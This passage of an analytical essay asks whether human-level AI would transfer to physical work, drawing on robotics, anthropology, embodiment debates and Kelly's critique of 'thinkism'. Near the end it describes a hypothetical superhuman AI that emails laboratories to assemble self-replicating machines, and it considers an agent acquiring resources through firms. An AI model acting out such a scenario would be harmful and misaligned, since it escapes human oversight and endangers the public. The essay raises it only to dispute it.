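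Binder thinks an AI could make up for its lack of experience through a large volume of practice. Most grasps and fine adjustments last only a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms or a simulator could practice vast numbers of them, and developers could copy the resulting skills to every machine. He expects an AI to acquire the know-how of skilled trades in a similar way. But simulators still reproduce the physics of many manipulation tasks poorly, and Inference Magazine points out that testing a better robot algorithm requires expensive real-world feedback.

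Developers can also train robots on the operators' experience. *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation*, by the robot manufacturer Sanctuary AI, explains that the company records people controlling its robots because its models need an enormous number of demonstrations. A robot trained this way would not need anything like a childhood. Its success would support the possibility claim but give less support to the transfer claim, because its skill would come from recordings of operators and not from general cognitive ability.

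The same company says that people teleoperate the robots in most videos in its series "Robots Doing Stuff". Binder does not see this as a problem, because he is interested here only in the hardware. He cites a newspaper's trial of NEO, a humanoid robot made by 1X, in which a remote operator with a virtual-reality headset loaded a dishwasher, fetched a bottle from a fridge and folded laundry. He reasons that a body that can fold some shirts can presumably fold others.

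Selection still weakens this evidence about the hardware, because companies choose which tasks to film and which attempts to publish. A viewer learns that the robot succeeded at least once, but not how often it dropped a plate or how long its joints lasted. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World* describes a substantial gap between what makers of home robots plan to show and what they have shown so far. Binder acknowledges that reliability is hard to judge from choreographed videos, and he has seen no humanoid dig or use power tools in them. He attributes the lack of such tasks to the choice of product, since safety matters more than strength in a home robot, and he points to industrial arms as evidence that engineers can build much stronger machines.

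Delay and poor touch feedback make human operators clumsy, which partly supports Binder's argument. If an operator does badly because signals take too long to reach the robot, a controller inside the robot could do better with the same arms. Binder therefore treats teleoperated performance as a lower limit on what a body can do. This reasoning does not extend to touch, because if a gripper has no sensor that can detect a slipping screw, a controller inside the robot lacks that information too. Large language models also have delays, because they are slow and usually run in distant data centres. Isola suspects that developers will overcome this but counts it among the present limitations.

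### Whether the definition of AGI assumes the conclusion

Binder's second step defines AGI as able to do essentially all remote work. A critic can object that this definition assumes what Binder wants to prove. If "remote work" includes every job a person can do over a control link, then operating a crane from an office is remote work, and AGI can operate cranes by definition. The only remaining question would be whether there were enough suitable machines.

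In August 2025 Byrnes described AGI as something that could, among other things, use arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice. A footnote in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a broader, loose definition of AGI as AI that can substitute for human labour across the economy, which makes the transfer claim nearly true by definition.

Remote work usually means work that people can do from home. Economists who estimated how many US jobs this covers used O*NET ratings listed by the Bureau of Labor Statistics to exclude jobs in which activities such as controlling machines, operating vehicles or handling objects are very important. A system that could do all the remaining jobs might never have operated a machine.

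Binder, who thinks an AGI confined to desk work is unlikely, replies that such work already demands the relevant skills. His examples are mechanical engineering and animation, which can be done remotely but involve spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He also sees early signs of physical ability in current language models, which can choose a robot arm's next action from a view of the scene, fly drones and design parts for 3D printing.

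This answers the charge of circularity, but only by turning the second step into a prediction that a system capable of all desk work would also have the skills needed to run machines. The prediction is plausible where the operator has time to think, as in deciding which valve to replace or moving a crane over a marked spot. It is less plausible for real-time control, which is also on Binder's list of skills. Few desk jobs require anyone to correct a movement within a fraction of a second. An animator can redraw a frame, and an engineer can rerun a calculation. The remote jobs that do require such quick corrections mostly involve operating machines, such as flying drones, and including those jobs in the definition makes the argument circular again.

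Researchers have begun to test the prediction directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) asked whether the strengths of language models carry over to robotics. They had several models control bodies including a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, using commands ranging from direct motor control to more abstract instructions.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a related experiment in programming a robot dog. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, attempted a series of tasks with the dog. The team that could use the company's model Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than the team that had only the internet. In 2026 the researchers gave the job to a newer model, Opus 4.7, without human help. It was about 20 times as fast as the best human team of the previous year,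 according to a summary in Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

One robot dog is a small sample, and newer models may do better. But Isola, who thinks language models could soon be quite competent at controlling robots in general, wrote in September 2026 that robots controlled by these models still performed far worse than purpose-built systems. Binder's prediction that skill at robot control will arrive along with desk skills therefore remains unconfirmed.

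## The view that societies, not individual minds, built these things

Even a skilled remote operator depends on other people, who designed the machine, made its parts and taught her much of what she knows. Some anthropologists think everyone depends on others to a similar degree, including people in the simplest societies. They credit human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations and that no one person could invent. If they are right, we shouldn't expect an artificial agent as clever as one person to match what whole societies did.

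### Stranded explorers

The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker hold that people can live almost anywhere because they reason about cause and effect and improvise tools to suit the place. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that no individual is clever enough to do this. They ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region made clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. They burned seal fat in soapstone lamps. They had no springy wood, so they lashed woven sinew to the backs of short bows to keep them from breaking. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any reader could work all this out alone.

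In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island. His expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. The island is rich in game, and the local Netsilik people call its main harbour "lots of fat". The crews had about two years to learn to live there, but they all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

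In his lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) uses a case from Australia. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper's Creek, where, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha people seemed to thrive. The explorers could not fish or hunt successfully. They lived for a time on fish that local people gave them and on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly, but Burke and Wills died.

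These cases are not controlled experiments. The explorers were hungry and often ill, which makes learning harder, and disasters attract more attention than expeditions that coped.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence, because they were living in their own territory. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The community lost its kayaks, bows and leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou and caught few char in their streams, and their population fell. They remembered that such tools had existed but could not recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and reintroduced the tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and their population grew.

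The survivors were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents, so intelligence was not enough to preserve what the community could do. Intelligence may still have been necessary, since Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik in two winters and a chimpanzee could not have.

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested whether people are born better than other apes at everything or mainly at learning from others (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved or judging which of two quantities was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution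 that an experimenter had demonstrated.

| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were ahead only in the social domain, and chimpanzees were much better at using the stick. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead in both domains. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that the rest of adult cognition largely develops from these skills.

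Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the results could instead reflect a special human ability to reason about hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than both ape species on the three physical tasks in which they had to work out a cause before acting, for example by inferring from a noise which cup held the reward. This reading would fit well with the views of Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The study therefore cannot show how much of an adult's advantage with physical things comes from teaching and how much from further brain development.

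### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, applied similar ideas to machines in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued against the expectation that an AI slightly cleverer than people would design better successors and soon leave humans far behind. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

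Chollet regards the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He writes that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence. He thinks most of what people call their intelligence is stored outside their heads, in books, computers and institutions. He therefore concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more today than a clever person does. He argues that if it could achieve more, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over their surroundings, and they do not.

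He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence suited to particular problems.

Yudkowsky answers this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who thinks every bias equally likely, and who has seen M heads and N tails, should put the probability of heads on the next toss at

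(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives tails a probability of 1/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule has no advantage if the coin is fair, but its estimates gradually approach the true odds for almost any biased coin, whereas a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with only one kind of coin. A person is more general still and would notice if heads and tails alternated. The theorem averages over all conceivable worlds, most of which have no pattern. In a world with patterns, such as this one, some methods are more general than others.

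That answers the objection based on the theorem, but not Chollet's point about culture. Laplace's rule provides no information about a particular coin until someone tosses it, and what people know about sewing boots or smelting iron likewise comes from a great many trials.

Yudkowsky replies to the argument about children raised in the wild that human infants have always had other humans around them, so evolution could produce brains that rely on company. That reliance does not show that every mind needs company, just as the lack of animals with wheels does not show that wheels are impossible. He dismisses the argument from high IQs because all human brains share one basic design, so the differences among them set no limit for other designs. Both replies support the possibility claim, but the second gives little support to the transfer claim because it is about superhuman minds.

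### The Apollo programme

Apollo, which landed the first people on the Moon in July 1969, is an extreme example of work that no one person could do. At its peak it employed 400,000 Americans and required the support of more than 20,000 firms and universities, according to NASA. Most of these people worked for contractors. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 376,700 contractor employees in 1965, up from 36,500 in 1960, while NASA's own staff reached 36,000 in 1966.

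American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes how NASA and its contractors divided the work. For the Saturn V rocket, Boeing built the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. Rocketdyne made the engines and IBM the instruments. More than 250 subcontractors supplied these companies, and together they delivered millions of parts. NASA's scientists and engineers planned the programme, wrote guidelines, awarded contracts and checked the results, but with a few important exceptions they did not build flight hardware.

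Nobody could have known in detail how all of it worked, and even people near the top did not always know what they had bought. When the second stage of the Saturn V developed problems, Wernher von Braun had his engineers take apart every one that North American delivered and examine each piece, which nearly halted production. James Webb, the head of NASA, told him to stop and trust American industry. At the meeting that followed, one of the engineers held up a rag and said they were finding things like it inside the stages. The two sides agreed to spend 10% of NASA's funding on expertise within the agency, partly so it could check its contractors.

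Organising all these people was a large part of the achievement. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), Owen Morris, formerly chief engineer of the lunar module, recalls that on earlier projects he knew almost everyone and could manage through personal relations. Apollo involved tens of thousands of people, and he thought getting them all to understand how the programme worked was probably the biggest challenge.

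When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had made only one human spaceflight, a 15-minute suborbital flight, but NASA could build on earlier work. In *Paving the way*, Cockrell and Wyman trace much of Apollo's foundation to research that began as early as the end of the Second World War. Several of Apollo's managers came from the government's aeronautics laboratories and were used to dealing with aircraft manufacturers, and Samuel Phillips, who ran the programme, had developed the Minuteman nuclear missile. Bill Tindall, who planned missions, remembers that mechanical engineers like him learned orbital mechanics and programming on smaller projects before Apollo.

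This record gives little reason to expect that a single artificial agent with the abilities of one good engineer could match Apollo. The programme had 400,000 workers at its peak, so an agent working the same hours a thousand times as fast would need 400 years to supply one year of that labour. Even that figure assumes that a faster mind could speed up all of the work, and it could not speed up welding or engine tests. The agent would also need an aircraft industry, a missile programme and a government willing to spend $24 billion.

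The example of Apollo may even overstate human abilities. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, objects that people cite the Moon landing because it succeeded and forget failed ventures such as the Arctic expeditions. It adds that Apollo's engineers were able to fail at building rockets until they had learned enough to succeed. However, the essay goes too far when it puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". Boyd and colleagues, who otherwise hold a similar view, think the average human probably is smarter, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds.

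### What artificial agents would inherit

Unlike a stranded explorer, an artificial agent could read the articles in which anthropologists describe how the Inuit made boots and bows. This is a large advantage, but Franklin also had a library, which was of little use because it did not contain what the Netsilik knew. Boyd and colleagues say their own account leaves out most of the details a person would need to make the tools. Some modern industrial knowledge is also undocumented, such as the methods the German company Zeiss uses to make its most precise mirrors. An agent would resemble Amundsen rather than Franklin only where people have recorded their knowledge or are willing to teach it.

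Agents can also be numerous. People reproduce slowly, and, as MIRI puts it in its reply, each newborn has to start from scratch because nobody can copy and paste knowledge into a brain. The economics newsletter Noahpinion points out that firms can run more agents by building more data centres. If one agent could do an engineer's desk work, 400,000 copies would supply enough minds for Apollo, which looked hopeless for a single agent. Backups would also protect agents from losing knowledge as the Polar Inuit did when the people who knew how to build kayaks died.

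But copies of one engineer all know the same things and are likely to overlook the same mistakes. Apollo's workforce was useful because its members knew different things, and copies would have to acquire that variety through different training or experience. Someone would also have to divide the work among them and check it, which Morris found so hard.

Yudkowsky expects machines to be much better than people at pooling what they know. He cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He blames their defeat on human speech being too slow for many brains to work as one. Chess favours his argument because players can't divide a game into parts and work on each separately. The people who built the Saturn V were no better connected than Kasparov's opponents, but they could divide the rocket into stages.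 Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players.

Chollet gave a different answer in posts quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion. He accepts that machines will be faster and have perfect memory, but thinks people can get much the same benefits from external tools. Noahpinion disagrees, arguing that a group of people can use only patterns that one person can grasp and explain to the next, whereas a computer can work with a complicated pattern as a whole. Such patterns clearly exist in language, but we don't know how many exist in metallurgy or construction.

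AlphaGo Zero is Yudkowsky's best evidence that a machine can do without an inherited culture. It started with no record of human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human player. He sees no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake human science in the same way. *Limits to Learning* replies that a computer can simulate Go perfectly but not the physical world, a limit that Sotala conceded. The accumulated trials of earlier generations are therefore much harder to replace when making boots or rocket engines.

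To test whether artificial agents can build up a culture of their own, researchers could give a group of them a problem that no single agent can solve and whose solution is not in their training data. They would replace the members at intervals, so that knowledge survived only in the notes and tools left behind, and compare the result with that of one agent given the same total computing time. If later generations kept improving after the single agent had stopped, that would be good evidence of cumulative culture. If the group only finished sooner, that would show just that agents working in parallel are faster. To test physical competence, the problem would also have to involve real materials, because a group can accumulate clever programs without learning how materials behave.

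Agents could use the existing society instead of forming their own. NASA hired firms to do most of the work on Apollo, and an agent with money and legal standing could place orders with the same kinds of firms. It would need enough expertise to recognise a bad engine, which is what NASA paid for with its 10%, but it would not need to know how to build one. Its success would then depend on whether firms were willing to deal with it. NASA secured their cooperation with public money and the president's backing.

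The evidence from culture therefore counts strongly against the idea that one mind of human ability could repeat alone what humans have built. It counts much less against the idea that a large number of agents could do so while working inside human society or trading with it, because they would have many of the things that made people successful. No adult has ever built a Moon rocket alone, so the transfer claim should be that an agent matching one educated adult could do what that adult can do with the same machines, suppliers and colleagues.

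## The view that physical skill depends on having a body

An educated adult who sits down at a crane's controls has lived in a body all her life. Many philosophers and roboticists think an artificial agent without that history would lack something essential, but they disagree about what, and their arguments support three separate claims.

- The concepts thesis: a mind can understand words such as "heavy" or "chair" only if it has a body.
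- The practice thesis: an agent can acquire a physical skill only by acting and noticing what happens, so reading and watching are not enough.
- The senses thesis: delicate handling requires particular senses, above all touch.

Someone can accept the practice thesis and reject the concepts thesis. A blacksmith, for example, might doubt that anyone could learn his trade from a book, but still believe that a historian who has never had the use of her limbs knows perfectly well what an anvil is.

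### Why reasoning came first

Alan Turing compared machines with and without bodies in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Turing thought the surest way to build an intelligent machine was to take a whole man and replace every part of him with machinery. The machine would have to roam the countryside to learn for itself, which Turing expected would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. He judged this too hard at the time and turned to a "brain" with little or no body. He suggested trying it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, though he suspected that learning languages depended too much on senses and movement.

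Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Yet *What Computers Can't Do*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quotes a passage in which even Simon expected engineers to automate a flexible nervous system long before flexible senses, hands or legs.

Hans Moravec gave the best-known version of this observation in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement evolved over about a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore find walking easier than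 arithmetic because they inherit highly developed brain machinery for it.

The age of an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, since evolution also took a very long time to produce flight. The paradox may also partly reflect which tasks people notice, because nobody remarks on tasks that are equally easy for people and machines. But if Moravec is even partly right, there is good reason to doubt the transfer claim. Much of what a novice already has when she starts on the crane would be specialised machinery for seeing and moving, and a system could match her on every test of reasoning without having anything like it. Moravec expected machines to catch up as computers became more powerful, so he did not dispute the possibility claim.

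Brooks drew a more radical conclusion in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He noted that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and less than half a billion more to get from insects to people. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings. Many robots of the time built a detailed internal description of a room and planned a route before moving. Brooks argued that the description got in the way, because a robot can look at the world whenever it needs information.

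Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors closely to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one steered it towards distant places. One of his group's robots, Herbert, roamed offices collecting empty drinks cans.

This approach worked for simple tasks but was less useful for those that require memory or foresight. The first Roomba vacuum cleaners, released in 2002 by a company Brooks co-founded, relied on similar reactive behaviour. Since 2015, some Roombas have built maps of the rooms they clean. A bridge builder depends far more on internal models, because steel has to be ordered months before it arrives. Brooks's early robots therefore show that some physical competence needs little reasoning, but not that large construction projects could be done without it.

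### Madeleine and the meaning of words

Dreyfus's influential argument that even thinking needs a body starts from how people recognise things. Someone who believes she is looking at a fresh apple sees a hazy layer on its skin as moisture, but if she believes the apple is wax, she sees the layer as dust. Someone who reaches for water but drinks milk tastes neither at first, and has to guess what is in her mouth before the taste makes sense. In both cases, a vague expectation about the whole gives the details their meaning.

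Dreyfus held that such expectations come from a body that is ready to handle things and is already involved in a situation, such as a meal. A computer, in his view, had to take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all. He therefore thought no programmer could reproduce these expectations by writing rules, even for a robot with wheels and manipulators.

Later progress has undermined one of Dreyfus's main examples, speech recognition. When he wrote, machines could distinguish between 20 and 100 sound patterns. He thought further progress unlikely because people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Learning systems without bodies now routinely transcribe speech. He was right that the methods of the time would not be enough, but large amounts of recorded speech turned out to be more useful than a body. In *Collins's incorrect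 depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence* (2008), Evan Selinger argues that Dreyfus was not criticising every possible form of AI. On that reading, the success of learning systems is less damaging to him.

The debate came to centre on a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. Madeleine J. was 60, blind from birth, and had cerebral palsy, which made her hands move involuntarily. In passages reproduced on the website Book Excerptise, Sacks calls her eloquent and exceptionally intelligent. She could not read Braille and relied on talking books and people who read to her. Doug Lenat, a computer scientist who was trying to give computers common sense, used her as a counterexample to Dreyfus. He argued that if she could become fluent with so little use of her body, a computer without a human-like body could too.

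The sociologist Harry Collins sided with Lenat in a debate with Dreyfus that ran from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) recalls that Dreyfus thought only a virtuoso could understand a practice, which implied that a good sports coach must have played at the highest level. Collins replied that large projects would then be impossible, because specialists have to understand colleagues whose work they cannot do. He calls this understanding interactional expertise, meaning that someone can speak the language of a trade fluently without being able to practise it.

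The idea has some experimental support. In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins reports that colour-blind people can pass as having normal colour vision in tests based on conversation alone, because they have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. After long immersion in gravitational-wave physics, Collins himself passed as a physicist when physicists questioned him, even though they knew only one of the people answering was a real physicist.

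Selinger objected that Madeleine was much less disembodied than a computer, since she had the ordinary human sense of up and down, movement and gravity. In the four-part exchange *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) debated how an entity with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that his evidence showed less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought.

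By 2020 Collins had found a second gap in Lenat's argument. Exposure to language is not enough to learn it, since cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human conversation and never learn to talk. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies and voices, and a computer has no such brain. But Collins thought that if engineers could build a machine that mimicked a human brain, it might learn from talk alone. He regarded AI research as, in effect, an attempt to find out whether they could.

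Large language models have since provided much of the answer. They learned mainly from text, and Brooks says that they became more proficient than people had expected, since most had assumed that a machine would first need experience of the world. A defender of the concepts thesis can reply that people with bodies wrote the text. Bakshi, for instance, cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's view that people construct abstract concepts from bodily experience through metaphor, as when they speak of grasping an idea. The concepts may have originated that way, but it does not follow that everyone who learns them needs the same experience, since colour-blind people seem to use the word "red" well enough.

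Even if the concepts thesis were true, it would not refute the transfer claim, because that claim concerns agents that already match humans at cognitive work. If understanding required a body, a program without one would never match humans at such work, so the claim would not apply to it. But fluency does not prove manual skill, and Collins himself insists that nobody can learn to ride a bicycle by talking about it.

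### Learning by acting

Dreyfus used cycling to illustrate what he called skilful coping. A practised cyclist can think about philosophy as she rides, but she risks falling if she starts to observe how she keeps her balance. Dreyfus thought that experts generally respond directly to a situation instead of applying rules to it, and that they learn to do this through long involvement.

Collins discusses this example in a reply to a version of Dreyfus (2007), *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. He accepts it as a description of people but denies that it limits machines, since engineers have already built a machine that rides a bicycle, using, as far as he knows, gyroscopes and a feedback system. He adds that on an asteroid, where gravity is so weak that a bicycle would topple very slowly, a person could stay upright by consciously following written rules. On Earth, people need trained reflexes because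 their brains are too slow to apply the rules in time.

Collins thought riding in traffic was different, because cyclists in China and America follow different conventions, which a rider can grasp only by living in the society. He could not foresee a machine that would manage it. Driverless taxis now operate in more than ten US cities. This suggests he underestimated machines, although the taxis' developers still have to map each new city.

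Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment on learning by acting in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark, then placed them in pairs in a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked. The other rode in a carriage, which a mechanical linkage moved and turned as the first kitten walked. Both saw much the same things, but only the first kitten could change what it saw by walking.

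Held and Hein tested ten such pairs. The walking kittens stretched out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided stepping onto glass above a drop. The passengers failed these tests, although their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the passengers behaved normally.

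Hein's *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies* describes a later experiment in which kittens could not learn to guide a reach by sight until they had learned to guide their walking by sight. Some skills may therefore have to be learned in a certain order, at least in cats.

These results concern basic links between sight and movement in young animals that had hardly seen anything before. They do not rule out that an adult or a program could learn a trade by watching. The passengers' quick recovery also suggests that they lacked only a small amount of experience.

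The experiment is more informative about the kind of data a learner needs. The passengers saw the scene shift but could not connect the shifts with their own movements. A film of a person's hands has the same problem, because it contains no motor commands. Recordings from a robot avoid it if they include the motor commands as well as the camera images, because a second robot with the same body can learn from them what each command did.

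Madeleine's later life offers some support for the practice thesis. She considered her hands worthless lumps of dough, but according to The Art of the Matter, a university blog, she first learned to use them to touch, feel and create at 60. A lifetime of books had not given her this skill. But one patient's case cannot show how much her general knowledge helped once she began.

Of the three theses, only the practice thesis could refute the transfer claim. People who are new to operating a crane have already spent about 20 years, or 117,000 waking hours, handling things. If what they learned in that time can be learned only by acting, a system that matches them only on cognitive tests will do worse than they do after the same amount of crane practice.

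Practice by a fleet of robots, as Binder proposes, might soon make up the difference. A thousand robots working day and night would accumulate 117,000 hours in five days. But an hour of robot practice may teach less than an hour of childhood, because a fleet that repeats a few tasks gains little new experience. A system that needed such training would also be evidence against the transfer claim, even if it became as skilled as the novices.

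### What hands feel

Brooks's September 2025 essay makes a detailed case for the senses thesis. Brooks thinks companies such as Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data to train humanoid robots. They plan to rely largely on videos of people using their hands. At Tesla, workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up.

He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips, though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round and takes four times as long.

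Fingertips normally supply a lot of information. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect gentle indentation, which lets a person feel shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and nerve endings respond when the skin stretches. Muscles and tendons also contain sensors for length and tension.

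A camera records very little of the force a person applies. Someone tightening a lid may use slight or considerable force, and the two videos can look the same. If they do, no learning method can recover the difference from video alone, however much there is. A robot might still discover the right force, but it would need its own trials as well as the video.

Supporters of training on video can point out that learning from huge data sets worked for speech, image labelling and language. Brooks answers that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited human perception. They cut recorded speech into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of the telephone industry's work on what listeners need to hear. They based image networks on research into the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. For language models, they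 divided text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store, transmit or play back touch.

This part of his argument is only an analogy. Some newer image models lack most of the structure he describes and perform as well when trained on enough pictures. But his point about missing information does not depend on the analogy.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. The usual method trains a policy, which maps current sensor readings to the action the robot should take now. People seem instead to follow a plan with several phases, using touch to adjust it as they go.

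Brooks sees more promise in a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from her own. The robot's fingers copy hers and record touch, while she feels some of the resistance at the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data but a long way from capturing everything a person senses. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

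Brooks has a commercial interest in this question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids will soon do the work. But the physiological evidence comes from other researchers, and Binder, who is much more optimistic about robots, accepts it.

### Working without normal hands

Binder thinks most tasks do not require a human-like hand. He asks readers how much they could do with their fists closed, with only two fingers or with mittens on, and thinks they could still do most tasks, though slowly and clumsily. People with numb fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can hold a brimming glass without spilling it. Some people whose hands are permanently numb learn to guide them by sight.

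An extreme case is Ian Waterman, who at 19 lost his sense of touch and limb position below the neck. In *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991), the neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole describes how Waterman learned to walk and use his hands again by watching his limbs. This takes constant concentration, and he is liable to fall if the lights go out.

People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that the wearer moves by pulling a cable. People born without arms have learned to fly planes, paint and compete in archery with their feet or mouths.

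These cases weaken the senses thesis, but few of the people in them lacked touch altogether. The user of a split hook can feel the cable pulling on the harness, and toes are sensitive too. Waterman comes closest to a robot that has cameras but no touch. But he had spent 19 years learning to move before his illness, so his recovery does not show that an agent could acquire such skills by sight alone.

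The evidence from numb fingers also supports both sides, because the woman in Johansson's laboratory did eventually light her match. Some employers may not care much about speed. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked around the clock would do three quarters as much in a day as someone on an eight-hour shift. But when an object slips in a fraction of a second, a robot that reacts slowly will drop it.

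Binder's other reply is that engineers can redesign the work. For example, a machine doesn't need to grip a hammer if they can mount the hammer on its arm. Brooks is criticising a different plan, that of humanoid makers who promise robots that can do existing jobs without such changes. Those robots would need more dexterity than a person in mittens has. Brooks and Binder therefore disagree less about hands than they seem to.

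Some of the tasks may also need less touch than Brooks assumed. He cited fifteen challenges devised by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Binder reports that within months a company demonstrated most of them with cameras and simple grippers.

If some work does require a rich sense of touch, agents will need better hardware to do it, but that does not make the transfer claim false. The claim concerns agents with suitable machines, and a gripper that cannot detect a slipping screw is not suitable for work that depends on detecting one. To refute the claim on these grounds, a critic would have to show that no manufactured sensor could ever do the job of a nerve ending. Collins notes that some people might deny that sensors could ever give a computer senses, perhaps because it is not alive or conscious. That may matter to a theory of mind, but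 a machine can tighten a bolt to the right torque whether or not it feels anything.

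## The view that experiments and delays limit every agent

Concrete takes about 28 days to reach the strength at which engineers usually test it, however skilled the workers who pour it. Some writers think delays like this limit an artificial agent more than the lack of a body or a culture does. They argue that an agent has to learn how the world works by trying things, that trials can't be rushed, and that some outcomes stay unpredictable however many trials the agent runs.

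Experiments and delays limit people too. A delay that holds up an engineer and an artificial agent equally does not make the agent less competent than the engineer. Such delays therefore don't count against the transfer claim, though they do count against the bolder expectation that a very fast or clever mind could do in days what takes people decades.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he attacks a scenario much like the end of Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars. In that scenario, a superhuman AI appears on the internet, learns to design proteins within hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better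 machines.

Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He thinks nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published, or design a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past experiments. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things can take years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

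In a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that simulations don't avoid the wait for experiments, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. A simpler model can help researchers pick out promising ideas, but they still have to check the model against real cells, at the speed of real cells.

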